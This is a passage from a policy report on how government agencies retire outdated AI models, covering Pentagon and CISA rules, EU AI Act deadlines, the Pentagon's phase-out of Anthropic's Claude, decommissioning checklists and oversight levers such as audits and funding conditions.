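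An office also has to repeat its tests for every release. If it follows three vendors that each release a new model every two months, it has 18 releases a year to test. If grading takes 100 hours each time, as it would for the chatbot, the office needs 1,800 hours a year, or about one full-time employee, for a single tool. An office that can't spare one will probably skip the tests.

The department has been slower than its own target. The main test is GenAI.mil, its platform of commercial AI tools for more than three million staff and contractors. The platform opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, that ChatGPT would join. The planned early-July launch slipped. ChatGPT and Grok went live on 31 August, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT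 join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. ChatGPT's launch came 203 days after OpenAI's announcement.

The version matters as much as the product. The GPT-5.6 series came out on 9 July, so the 30-day limit ended on 8 August. On 31 August, a person familiar with the work at OpenAI told DefenseScoop that Pentagon staff would "soon" be able to chat with GPT-5.6 Terra, which made the Pentagon at least 23 days late. Civilian agencies waited one day, but the comparison is unfair because the Pentagon's version had to clear a higher security level, Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive unclassified data.

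One late model is weak evidence, and adding a new vendor usually takes longer than updating a product already in use. A fairer test is how quickly the first OpenAI release after 31 August reached the platform. The department should know this, because Hegseth ordered monthly reports on how fast the priority projects, including GenAI.mil, deploy new AI. He did not require the department to publish the reports, but its inspector general can ask for them.

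Another part of the same memo has worked against the 30-day rule. Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, but Anthropic wanted terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and use with lethal autonomous weapons. The dispute kept Claude off the platform, so during that time the department could not meet its 30-day goal for any of Anthropic's models. The department also labeled the company a supply-chain risk and told staff to remove its products from national security systems. In August a federal judge called the department's actions "illegal and baseless", Vincent reported.

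The 30-day rule also doesn't require offices to remove old models, so an office can add a new model to its menu within 30 days and let staff keep using the old one for years. Under the memo, decisions about "deprecation" depend mainly on how much people use a tool and how it affects the mission. Heavy use is a poor reason to keep a flawed model, since British police forces were attached to the setting that produced most of the wrong leads.

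A rule requiring agencies to keep their models current would do more to retire old ones if it set two deadlines. The agency would have 30 days to make the new version available for testing and, once that version passed, another 30 days to remove the old one. Offices that use a model to draft memos could meet these deadlines. Testing should have no fixed time limit for a tool that helps decide whom to strike or whose benefits to stop.

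Hegseth's instruction on system design may be more useful for retiring old models than the 30-day limit. Managers who buy AI must require designs that let an outside company replace a component without the main contractor's help. If they enforce this requirement, the department could replace an embedded model even when the contractor that chose it won't cooperate.

### Rules on unsupported technology

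The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks, issues orders called binding operational directives (BODs). BOD 26-02, issued in February 2026, covers *edge devices*, which are firewalls, routers and other equipment located where an agency's network meets the internet. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet CISA wrote with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, defines a device as unsupported when its manufacturer no longer looks for defects in its software or issues fixes.

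The directive has what the rules on AI models lack, namely a definition, a list and a series of dates. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* sets them out:

- Agencies must immediately update any device they can update without breaking an essential function.
- Within three months, they must inventory every device on CISA's list of unsupported equipment.
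- Within a year, by about February 2027, they must replace the devices whose support had already ended.
- Within 18 months, by about August 2027, they must remove all the devices they have identified.

The directive also covers network equipment that contractors manage and services they host for agencies, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape with Sweeping Mandate*. The same coverage would be valuable in a rule on AI models, because contractors hold many of the models.

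BOD 26-02 can't cover a model, however, because a model isn't a network device. CISA's newer directive, BOD 26-04, applies to security flaws in all kinds of federal civilian systems. CISA (2026) issued it on 10 June to make agencies fix the most dangerous flaws first. It replaced two older directives, and ExecutiveGov lists the four questions that now set the urgency of a fix:

- Can the public reach the system?
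- Is the flaw in CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers have already used?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- How much control would the attacker gain?

For the benefits chatbot, asking these questions would reveal a hole in the server software that runs the model, but not worse answers in Spanish, because those don't involve an attack. FedRAMP (2026) told cloud providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026, so hosted services should get faster security fixes, but these fixes don't change the model's answers. Contractors are not directly bound, although agencies must check that their contracts support the new rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

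The best candidate for a rule on outdated models is SA-22, a control in NIST's catalog of security requirements for federal systems. When the developer, vendor or manufacturer stops supporting a system component, SA-22 requires the agency to replace it or arrange support from its own staff or an outside provider. OMB defines an AI model as part of an information system, so an assessor could reasonably treat a model as a component. SANS, a cybersecurity training company, links BOD 26-02 to OMB's policy *Managing Information as a Strategic Resource*, which tells agencies to phase out unsupported systems and components generally.

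SA-22 is hard to apply to AI models for two reasons. Companies rarely announce an end of support for models whose files anyone can download, so there may be no date to enforce. It is also unclear what counts as support for a model with fixed weights. A firewall's maker can patch the firewall and leave everything else unchanged, but a model's maker usually corrects a flaw in the weights by releasing a new version. Read literally, CISA's definition could make every version with fixed weights unsupported from the day it is released.

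An agency could write into its own security policy that a model counts as unsupported 12 months after its maker releases a replacement, or as soon as the maker says it will stop fixing or investigating flaws in that version. The authorizing official could then treat use of such a model as a breach of policy. The agency should also accept in-house support as the control's alternative only if its staff have tested the model in the past year and can show how they would correct a flaw.

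Agencies shouldn't copy the part of CISA's advice that covers automatic updates. The fact sheet tells organizations to turn them on for all devices. That is sensible for a router, which still sends traffic to the same places after a patch, but an updated model may give a claimant a different answer.

An agency could, however, borrow BOD 26-04's method to rank models with known flaws. It would ask whether the model's output reaches the public, whether anyone has recorded real harm, whether the error can repeat without a person seeing it, and how much one person could lose. The face-matching software would score badly on at least two of these questions, though it would raise no concern under CISA's own.

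### Approvals that run out

Most rules let a model run until somebody objects. When an approval has an end date, the people who want to keep the model have to justify keeping it. US agencies already do this for a few uses of AI, since the chief AI officer must recertify each waiver of OMB's safeguards every year. This requirement doesn't cover models that meet the safeguards on paper or that agencies never labeled high-impact. Authorizations to operate don't need an end date either.

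An agency can set end dates for its AI tools itself, but renewing every tool each year would take a lot of work. The IRS has 126 active AI uses, so its depleted governance team would have to make about one renewal decision every two working days. Staff would soon be signing last year's form again without a new review. It makes more sense to require annual renewal for tools that affect people's money, liberty or health, and to give the rest two or three years.

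The European Union has a legal deadline for old systems. Its AI Act puts extra duties on *high-risk* AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, education, migration, biometrics and access to public benefits. Their providers must assess whether the systems meet the Act's requirements, and the agencies that use them have duties too. The EU was due to apply most of this from August 2026, but lawmakers postponed it in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July. These are the dates that now matter for public agencies:

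| What the rule covers | Date |
|---|---|
| Most banned uses of AI, whatever the system's age | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Makers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| New stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| New high-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
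| AI in the EU's large shared databases, if in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

The date for public authorities comes from *Article 111* of the EU AI Act. Generally, an older high-risk system has to comply only if its design changes significantly after the duties begin, so a private company could run an unchanged system indefinitely. But the providers and users of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 "in any case". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm summary, applies the 2030 date to "any type of AI system", but the article covers only high-risk systems.

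The amendments kept the 2030 deadline but changed which systems count as old. The cut-off was previously 2 August 2026. In the final text (Council of the European Union, 2026), it is the day the high-risk duties begin, which is 2 December 2027 for a benefits tool. An agency therefore has 16 more months to put such a tool into service and still wait until 2030 to comply.

A system's exemption may also cover copies that a vendor sells later. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), one lawful sale before the cut-off lets the vendor keep selling the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. On that reading, an agency could buy a 2026 design in 2029 and have no obligations under the high-risk rules until August 2030.

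Any significant design change after the cut-off brings in all the duties at once, including the assessment, which gives agencies a reason not to update. The article doesn't define a significant change, so lawyers will have to argue over whether a new model version is one. A manager who isn't sure may decide to keep the old version until 2030. The regulators could reduce this risk by issuing guidance that an upgrade does not end the exemption if it is made to fix a known flaw and is backed by side-by-side tests.

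The 2030 date also lets an agency keep a ten-year-old model, provided the system meets the requirements by then. Some old models will probably have to be retired anyway, because their makers no longer have the records of training data and testing that an assessment needs. The 2027 date for general-purpose models could have a similar effect earlier, if a company finds it easier to withdraw an old model than to document it. Withdrawal would remove hosted copies but not files that agencies had already downloaded.

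Legislators can set much shorter deadlines when they want to. Providers of older systems that generate text, images, audio or video got until 2 December 2026, four months after the general date, to start marking their output as AI-generated. Marking output is easier than proving that a benefits tool is fair, but that explains only part of the difference between four months and four years.

### One flawed model under all four rules

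Suppose, as an invented example, that the benefits agency also has a model that sorts paper claims into "urgent" and "routine". The agency downloaded the model's files in June 2024 and runs them on its own servers, without a contractor. On 1 February 2026 its testers find that the model marks 4% of urgent English claims and 12% of urgent Spanish ones as routine. The maker has since released a better version. The agency gets 500 urgent Spanish claims a month, so the eight-point gap delays about 40 extra claims in that time.

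**The vendor's schedule** does nothing. The maker may have stopped offering the version years ago, but it can't reach the agency's servers.

**The 30-day rule** has no effect here either. It binds only the Pentagon and mainly affects what the department buys, and the agency isn't buying anything. Even if a similar rule put the newer version on the agency's servers, staff could keep using the old one for the sorting.

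The end-of-support rules probably don't cover the model, because it isn't an edge device and its tendency to misjudge Spanish claims isn't a security flaw. An assessor might raise SA-22 at the next security review, but the agency could reply that its own data scientists support the model.

Only an approval with an end date works, because otherwise nobody has to decide whether to keep the model. If the approval runs out on 1 July, the responsible official has to look at the February test and decide whether to sign again. By then the gap will have delayed about 200 claims. If the sorting counts as high-risk, an agency in an EU country would have to comply with the EU AI Act by 2 August 2030, 54 months after the test. At the same rate, the gap would have delayed about 2,160 claims by then.

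| Rule | What it forces | What it misses | Main cost | Catches the claims model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor schedule | All customers leave a hosted version by a set date | Files that agencies or contractors hold; flaws that appear before the date | Retesting on the vendor's timetable | No |
| 30-day rule | New models arrive quickly | Old models that stay beside new ones; every agency outside the Pentagon | Constant testing, with little time for each test | No |
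| End-of-support rules | Agencies remove technology its maker has abandoned | Bias and wrong answers; models with no support date | Inventories and replacements | Not under CISA's directives; possibly under SA-22 |
| Expiring approval | A new decision by a set date | Uses that nobody recorded; renewals without tests | Staff time for renewals | Yes, after 5 months |
| EU transition date | Older public-sector systems meet the high-risk rules | Systems that aren't high-risk | Years of delay, and a reason not to update | Yes, after 54 months |

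Even the expiring approval catches the model only because the renewal date happens to come soon after the test. If the testers had found the problem on 2 July, the model could have run for almost another year. OMB's duty to stop a high-impact use whose risks the agency can't reduce would apply sooner, but only if the agency had given the tool that label. The agency therefore needs a rule with both a date and a trigger. For a self-hosted model there is no contract to put it in, so it has to go into the agency's own policy:

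> No model version may run for more than 12 months without a new approval, which must be based on tests from the past 90 days that report results for each affected group. If there is no new approval by the end date, the system's operator must switch the version off. If a test finds a serious flaw, the approval ends 30 days after the test result, whatever its original end date, unless the authorizing official signs a new one that names the flaw and the safeguards against it. Each approval must name the latest version the maker offers and give the reason for not using it.

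Under this rule, the claims model's approval would have ended on 3 March 2026, after the gap had delayed about 40 claims. The agency would still need somebody to run the tests, since an undetected flaw won't trigger the rule. The rule might also tempt a manager to test less often, but the fixed end date limits that temptation because the approval runs out anyway without recent tests.

The authorizing official should enforce the rule. An agency that can't test every model every year should start with the self-hosted and embedded ones.

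## Switching a model off and checking that it is gone

A model can keep running after its approval expires, so somebody has to move the work, save the records, cut access and then show that nothing still calls the old version. The Pentagon went through much of this in 2026, when it removed Anthropic's Claude from its systems. It was banning a vendor after a dispute over usage limits rather than retiring an outdated model, so the case shows how forced removal works but isn't evidence about Claude's quality.

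### Seven months to remove Claude

Pentagon officials said the military must be able to use AI for "all lawful purposes" and that no vendor should restrict a critical capability (O'Brien and Toropin, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, 2026). Anthropic said it supported every lawful national security use except the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told all agencies to stop using the company's technology and allowed six months for the phase-out (Nextgov, *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology*, 2026).

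The deadline then moved twice. Six months from the order would have ended on 27 August. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, set a limit of 180 days, which ran to 2 September. Her nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the count, moving the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense (2026). On 5 October a Pentagon official said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish account of BBC reporting, noted that nobody had explained why the removal ran more than a month past the August deadline. The April memo probably explains most of the delay, since the official spoke only six days after the final deadline.

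Early estimates of how long replacement would take varied widely, partly because they covered different tasks. Scientific American reported that swapping the model itself takes minutes. But Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months* reported that users inside the department thought the replacement could take up to 18 months because they would have to rebuild integrations and revalidate systems.

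The Pentagon says the removal took about seven months. Perhaps the users were too pessimistic about the time needed. The Pentagon may also have stopped using Claude before it had revalidated everything that had depended on it, so an auditor should ask both when it stopped using the model and when it finished revalidating.

### A schedule for one chatbot

The benefits agency has a much smaller job. It is keeping gpt-4o for Spanish questions until 15 September 2026, about two weeks before Microsoft retires that version. The dates below are invented and assume the contractor has fixed gpt-4.1's Spanish answers by August. If it hasn't, Spanish speakers go to phone staff on 15 September and the other steps stay the same.

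| Step | Date | What an auditor should ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Close gpt-4o to new users | 6 July | The setting that blocks new deployments, and a failed attempt to create one |
| Run both versions | 6 July to 15 September | Test results for both, by language |
| Move instructions, data and connected tools | By 14 August | A list of every item, with the name of whoever moved and tested it |
| Retrain staff | 17 to 28 August | The share of planted errors that staff caught |
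| Save the records | By 11 September | One past answer, picked at random and traced from start to finish |
| Cut access | 15 to 22 September | The revoked keys and deleted deployments |
| Test that calls fail | 22 September and 23 October | Error messages, usage logs and bills |

### Closing the old version and running both

An agency first closes the old version to new users, because each one adds to the work of removing it. GSA did this across government on the day of Trump's order. Nextgov reported that GSA had announced it would drop Anthropic from its shared AI platform and purchasing schedule, and had ended the company's discount deal. This made new purchases harder but did not remove the copies of Claude already in use.

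Microsoft lets existing customers create new deployments of a deprecated model version, so the agency can't rely on the provider to prevent them. An administrator has to block new deployments in the agency's own cloud account, and the contractor has to do the same in its account.

During the overlap, the new version should take over real work in stages. The benefits chatbot gets about 20,000 Spanish questions a month. The agency could send a tenth of them to gpt-4.1 in mid-August, half by the end of the month and all of them by 15 September. Bilingual staff, who already check 100 answers a week, should take most of them from the new version. If they find a wrong appeal deadline, the agency can stop the rollout while only some claimants are exposed to the error. The Pentagon also had an overlap in June, when it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems,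 according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

An overlap matters most where staff can no longer do the work by hand. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) quotes Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, as saying that planning 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours with AI. Palantir sells this kind of software, so he has reason to exaggerate the saving. But a unit that has reassigned even half of those 50 people can't return to planning by hand for a week while technicians change models. The benefits agency can fall back on its phone staff only if it still employs enough of them.

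### Moving what surrounds the model

The Pentagon had to remove Claude from each integration separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could be used on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that software changes at the Pentagon can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Capacity reported that Claude was often part of existing systems for software development, analysis and automation, which made it hard to remove without disrupting other work.

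For the chatbot, the contractor should list these items and test each one on the new version:

- the standing instructions, and any prompts that staff have saved for themselves
- the handbook index, which needs reprocessing if the embedding model changes too
- connections to other systems, such as a claim-status lookup
- scheduled jobs, especially those that run monthly or quarterly
- settings in the code that the new version may reject.

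Searching the code for "gpt-4o" will miss some of these. On Azure a customer can give a deployment any name, so the code may mention only "claims-helper". The contractor should search for the deployment names as well as the model name.

An agency often needs the old vendor's help to leave. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026), and Trump threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't want troops to lose important tools during combat. The benefits agency can require the same help through the "Leaving" clause in its contract, which is much easier than a public fight.

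### Teaching staff the new model's mistakes

Kahn, who studies automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much), expected a slightly higher risk of it early in the change, while staff were still checking for Claude's mistakes. She thought the people who had built the most customized work around Claude were most at risk.

Training should therefore start from the side-by-side test. The agency can show claims staff 20 questions that gpt-4.1 got wrong and gpt-4o got right, then plant errors of the same kind in their normal work. If staff catch fewer of these errors than they used to catch from gpt-4o, a second person should check the answers for longer.

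Some staff won't want to give up a model. Pentagon employees and contractors told Reuters in March that they considered Claude better than the alternatives. Some were delaying the switch and others were preparing to go back to Claude, expecting the dispute to end, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). The deadline later slipped, and in August a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon, which gave them some reason to wait. But on 25 September, four days before the final deadline, an appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk by two votes to one, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

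An ordinary retirement seldom ends up in court, but staff will still wait if they think the date might change. The agency should announce one date, name the only person who can change it, and publish the reason for any change.

### Saving the records before the cut

If a claimant appeals in 2029 because the chatbot gave her the wrong deadline in August 2026, the agency will need a record of her question, the handbook pages the search found, the chatbot's answer, the time, the model version and the instructions it was using that day. Auditors will also want the test results, the retirement notices, the signed decision to keep the old version and the log of the switch-off.

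GSA's standard clause includes a deletion rule, so the agency should collect the records and check that they open before the contract ends. Federal agencies also need an approved schedule before they destroy records. Chat logs are full of personal details, so the archive needs its own access limits and deletion date.

A good check is to ask somebody outside the project to reconstruct how the chatbot reached one answer from six months ago. The standing instructions are often missing, because the contractor may have overwritten the old version with each change.

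The agency should also test the old model one last time. It can run its 1,000 test questions, and the questions from any open appeal, ten times each and save the answers. A reviewer in 2029 will then have some evidence of how often the model gave the wrong deadline.

For a self-hosted model, such as the one that sorts paper claims, the agency can keep a single sealed copy of the files. A named records officer should hold it offline, and nobody should be able to run it without written permission. The agency hasn't really retired the model if several people can access the copy.

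### Cutting access

Before switching the old version off for good, the agency should block it for an hour on a quiet morning and see who reports problems. This often reveals users who aren't on any list, such as a regional office that built its own spreadsheet tool that calls the model. An hour-long test can miss a job that runs once a month, so the agency still needs to check the logs.

On 15 September the agency revokes every key and login that works with gpt-4o but leaves the deployment in place, so that an administrator can restore access in minutes if something essential breaks. On 22 September the agency deletes the deployment. If it is retiring the model because of a serious flaw, the agency should delete the deployment at once.

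Some units will ask for more time. CBS News reported that Davies's March memo made her the only person who could grant an exemption. A unit had to show that the work was mission-critical and had no viable alternative, and submit a plan to reduce the risk. Those are good conditions for any agency to copy, with an end date added to each exemption. The list of exemptions is also useful evidence, since any exemption still in force on 5 October would contradict the statement that use had ended.

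Contractors are harder to check. A lawyer quoted in The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) said most vendors would struggle to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain. Amodei said the ban covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, and Microsoft concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on other projects. A contractor could therefore keep Claude in one division and remove it from another, which makes removal harder to certify. A certificate is of little use unless it names the product, the contract, the subcontractors and the date of the last call to the model.

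### Testing that calls fail

A tester calls each old deployment with each old key, from both the agency's network and the contractor's. The tester then sends the same call to the new version from the same place. If that call also fails, the old deployment's failure to respond may only mean that the network is down.

| Result of the test call | What it means | What could still be running |
|---|---|---|
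| Normal answer | Some model is still answering | The old version, or a replacement that the provider swapped in automatically |
| Access refused (errors 401 and 403) | This key no longer works | The model, for anyone with another key |
| Not found (error 404) | This deployment doesn't exist | Other deployments of the same version |
| Gone (error 410) | The provider has retired the version | Copies on another cloud or on somebody's own servers |
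| No reply | Nothing, until the tester finds out why | Anything |

When a call does get an answer, the tester should read the version name in the data returned with it. Asking the chatbot which model it is doesn't work well, because models often give the wrong name.

The tester also has to use the chatbot as a claimant would, because a program can conceal a failed call by returning a stored reply, as the dog-breed app did.

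The next step is to rerun the cloud query from the inventory stage in every account and region to confirm that no deployment of the old version remains. The usage logs and the bill should show no calls to it for at least a month, or for a full quarter if any connected job runs quarterly. This is why there is a second test on 23 October, which would also catch anyone who had quietly gone back to the old version.

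When a model is embedded in a contractor's product, the agency may have no keys or logs to check. Testers can instead ask the product questions that the old and new versions reliably answer differently, repeating each one several times. If the product keeps answering like the old version, the contractor needs to explain why. These tests are weaker evidence than a log, because a contractor could alter the answers by changing the model's instructions without replacing the model.

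For self-hosted models, technicians can calculate a digital fingerprint of the model's files and search servers, backups and test machines for matches. Renaming a file doesn't change the fingerprint, but compressing or retraining the model does, so the search should also flag any very large file that nobody can account for.

### Conflicting accounts of Maven

Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved off Claude, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He said all the work on Maven, the Palantir system that the military uses for intelligence and targeting, had moved "months ago". But according to Genbeta's account of a BBC report, former defense officials and contractors said the military was using Claude until late September,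 including in operations against Iran, and Claude was still in Maven more than a month after Hegseth's August deadline.

None of these people is a neutral witness. Michael led the negotiations with Anthropic and had promised to finish on time. Most of the BBC's sources were anonymous, and contractors who preferred Claude may have wanted to show that the military couldn't do without it. Sankar said on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, but his company runs Maven, and his remark doesn't show when the change happened.

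Both accounts could be partly true. Sankar said that people who build AI applications choose their own models, so Palantir could have made another model the default in the spring while some teams kept choosing Claude until someone removed it as an option. In that case, Michael was describing the day the replacement became available, and the BBC's sources the last day anyone used Claude.

The 90% figure has a similar problem, because Michael didn't say what he was counting. Suppose the department had moved 180 of 200 systems off Claude. If the other 20 were the busiest, most of the daily queries could still have been going to Claude. The Pentagon had an official website for reporting compliance, but self-reports are weak evidence, as the Agriculture Department's inspectors found with its AI inventory.

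The date of each system's last successful call to Claude could probably settle whether the model is still in use. Someone who didn't manage the move should extract that date from the logs of the software and the cloud host. An auditor of any retirement should ask for it before accepting any percentage reported for the retirement, and should treat "moved", "replaced" and "stopped using" as separate claims, each with its own date.

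### What the change cost and what it brought

Michael said the move had "been great". He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. Sankar said the change had no operational impact. Both were reporting impressions rather than test results, and both had reasons to be pleased. The BBC's sources, who had called Claude fundamental for processing large amounts of information, were also giving opinions. Comparing the old and new models on the same intelligence reports would provide much better evidence.

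One official told DefenseScoop that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official was comparing a commercial product with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, and blamed missing features. Staff couldn't build AI agents on the platform or connect it to their email. Claude would probably have been much slower with the same limits, so the twelvefold difference doesn't measure the effect of the ban.

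Michael also said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, because the leading model changes so often. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the department's classified networks. The defense contractor Lockheed Martin expected the ban to have minimal impact because the company didn't depend on a single AI vendor for any part of its work.

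Civilian agencies need a spare model too, but each spare needs its own tests, and a small benefits office can't afford to run four. One tested spare is a sensible minimum for a tool that claimants depend on. The office should send it some real questions every month, because a spare that nobody has used for a year may not work when the agency needs it.

According to Sankar, the Pentagon's new mix includes open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. If the department runs them on its own machines, it will have to retire them itself.

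## What to do when an agency does not act

Suppose the benefits agency ignores the test of its claims model. The model still delays about 40 extra urgent Spanish claims a month, and its maker still offers a better version, but the officials who could switch the old one off haven't done so. An auditor can't switch it off, but can bring in people with more power. The table lists the main kinds of pressure, from mild to strong.

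| Pressure | Who holds it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Published finding | Inspectors general, GAO and other auditors | Seven to eight months in a Dutch case |
| Recommendation with follow-up | The same auditors | 180 days for an agency to answer GAO; OMB had not acted on one after nine years |
| Published waivers | Chief AI officers, under OMB's rules | 30 days to report a waiver |
| Scorecard | A congressional committee | Months between grades |
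| Condition on money | Congress, OMB and the boards of special funds | Until the next payment or budget |
| Regulator's order | Data protection regulators in the EU and Britain | Quick once issued, but the investigation can take months or years |
| Statute | Congress | Years |
| Court ruling | A judge, once somebody sues | Three years in an Arkansas case |

At 40 claims a month, an eight-month wait means 320 late claims, and a three-year wait means 1,440. The auditor should therefore start the slow kinds of action early instead of trying each kind in turn.

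### A finding that stopped a Dutch algorithm

The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors, judges and prisons about suspects and offenders. In 2018 it began using OxRec, an algorithm that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. Staff used it about 44,000 times a year, according to the justice inspectorate's (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) press release *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026). They formed their own view first, then used OxRec to check it.

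Inspectors found that the OxRec software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners and gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571. Without such errors, the risk category would have been different in about 21% of cases for general reoffending and 6% for violent reoffending, according to the government's letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). At 44,000 uses a year, that is about 9,200 wrong categories for general reoffending. The inspectors also found that the underlying data were old and came from a different group of people, and that two variables, income and neighbourhood, could lead to discrimination.

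The inspectorate recommended that the service fix the errors quickly or stop using OxRec, but it did not order a shutdown. It also asked for a progress report every six months. The service and the ministry had known the provisional findings since mid-2025, and the service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn. But it did not pause OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the government sent the report to parliament. Publication may have prompted the pause. The state secretary, van Bruggen (2026), explained the timing differently in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, writing that the pause affected the daily work of many staff and that the service needed time to agree on new ways of working.

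The service plans to bring OxRec back after the repairs, so auditors still need to check the restart. The state secretary promised parliament an update in autumn 2026. Even so, the finding brought results much sooner than the law would have, since the inspectorate concluded that the EU's AI Act would apply to OxRec only from 2030.

Nobody can tell how much harm the errors did. The government said it could not reconstruct whether probation officers would have given different advice without them. The service could have avoided this by recording each officer's view before and after they saw the score.

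US inspectors general have a faster route for particularly serious problems. By law, they must report these immediately to the agency head, who has seven days to pass the report to Congress.

### Recommendations without a deadline

OMB agreed to GAO's 2016 recommendation on legacy systems, and GAO later made it a priority recommendation. OMB had still not carried it out by July 2025, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2025). GAO cannot compel an agency to act, so it asked Congress to consider requiring modernization plans by law. A month later, GAO still listed that request as open.

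GAO made eight more recommendations to seven agencies in the 2025 audit. Three agencies agreed, three neither agreed nor disagreed, and one disagreed, after which GAO revised its recommendation. Even the three that agreed may delay, as OMB did.

Federal law gives an agency 180 days to tell Congress what it has done about a GAO recommendation, but the agency can answer that it is still considering the matter. An auditor can make that answer harder to give by stating what evidence will close the recommendation, so that a new plan or working group would not be enough. For the claims model, the recommendation could be: "By 1 September, remove the version downloaded in June 2024 from every server, and give the inspector general logs that show no use for 30 days."

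Publishing waivers puts pressure on agencies with little extra work, because outsiders can read an agency's reason for skipping a safeguard. If an agency relabels a tool to avoid needing a waiver, auditors can publish the old and new labels together with the agency's explanation for the change.

Scorecards make agencies easier to compare. Since 2015 the House oversight committee has graded large agencies on how they manage IT, and an agency head is more likely to notice an F than one recommendation among dozens. A grade for AI could be based on the share of an agency's model versions that are past their end date without a new signed approval. Grading the average age of models would be a mistake, because an agency could raise its score by adopting new versions without testing them.

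### Holding money until the old system is off

The Technology Modernization Fund pays the upfront costs of replacing old technology, and agencies repay it from later savings, according to an opinion piece, the Washington Examiner's *To fix federal IT, we need the Technology Modernization Fund* (2026). The fund would be a natural place to attach conditions, but Congress has kept its future uncertain:

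- **12 December 2025:** the fund's authority expired, which froze nearly $200 million, according to FedScoop's *Congress tees up spending package to extend TMF authorization through September*. GSA, which runs the fund, could manage existing projects but not make new awards, as GovCIO Media's *Impending TMF Sunset Redirects Federal Modernization Trajectories* explained.
- **Early 2026:** Congress extended the authority to 30 September.
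- **2 September 2026:** the president signed a stopgap law that moved the end date to 11 December, according to Smith (2026), in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*. The bill text from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) changes only the date, so it adds no new conditions on the money.

The Modernizing Government Technology Reform Act would renew the fund for longer. In July, six organizations urged Congress to pass it (Federation of American Scientists, *Pass S.3306/H.R.2985*). The House version would release money in steps as projects make measurable progress and let the government suspend funding if an agency gave misleading information, according to a summary by Quiver Quantitative. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, a renewal bill would also require each agency to update a list of its high-risk legacy systems every year.

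These steps would help only if they included shutting down the old system. The fund announced four new investments in the autumn, worth about $83.4 million (Will, 2026, *New TMF investments*). One gives the Agriculture Department $10 million to merge ten environmental review systems into a single platform. The fund could hold back $2 million of that and release $200,000 as the department shuts down each old system. Otherwise the department could launch the platform and keep several of the old systems running.

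The hold has to be in place before the fund transfers the money. Another of the four investments, $17.3 million for AI agents at the State Department, began in July, and the fund had transferred more than half of that sum by the time of the announcement.

Congress can attach similar conditions when it passes an agency's annual budget, and OMB can do so when it releases the money. For the claims model, Congress could withhold the money the benefits agency wants for new AI tools until the agency shuts off the old model. It should not withhold the money for testing the replacement, since that would delay the old model's retirement.

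### The Legacy IT Reduction Act

In April 2026, nine months after GAO turned to Congress, Representative Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 8408 with two Republican colleagues. It is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Legacy IT Reduction Act of 2026*, and it would put large agencies on this timetable:

| Time after the bill becomes law | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 180 days | OMB issues guidance, including criteria for what counts as a legacy system |
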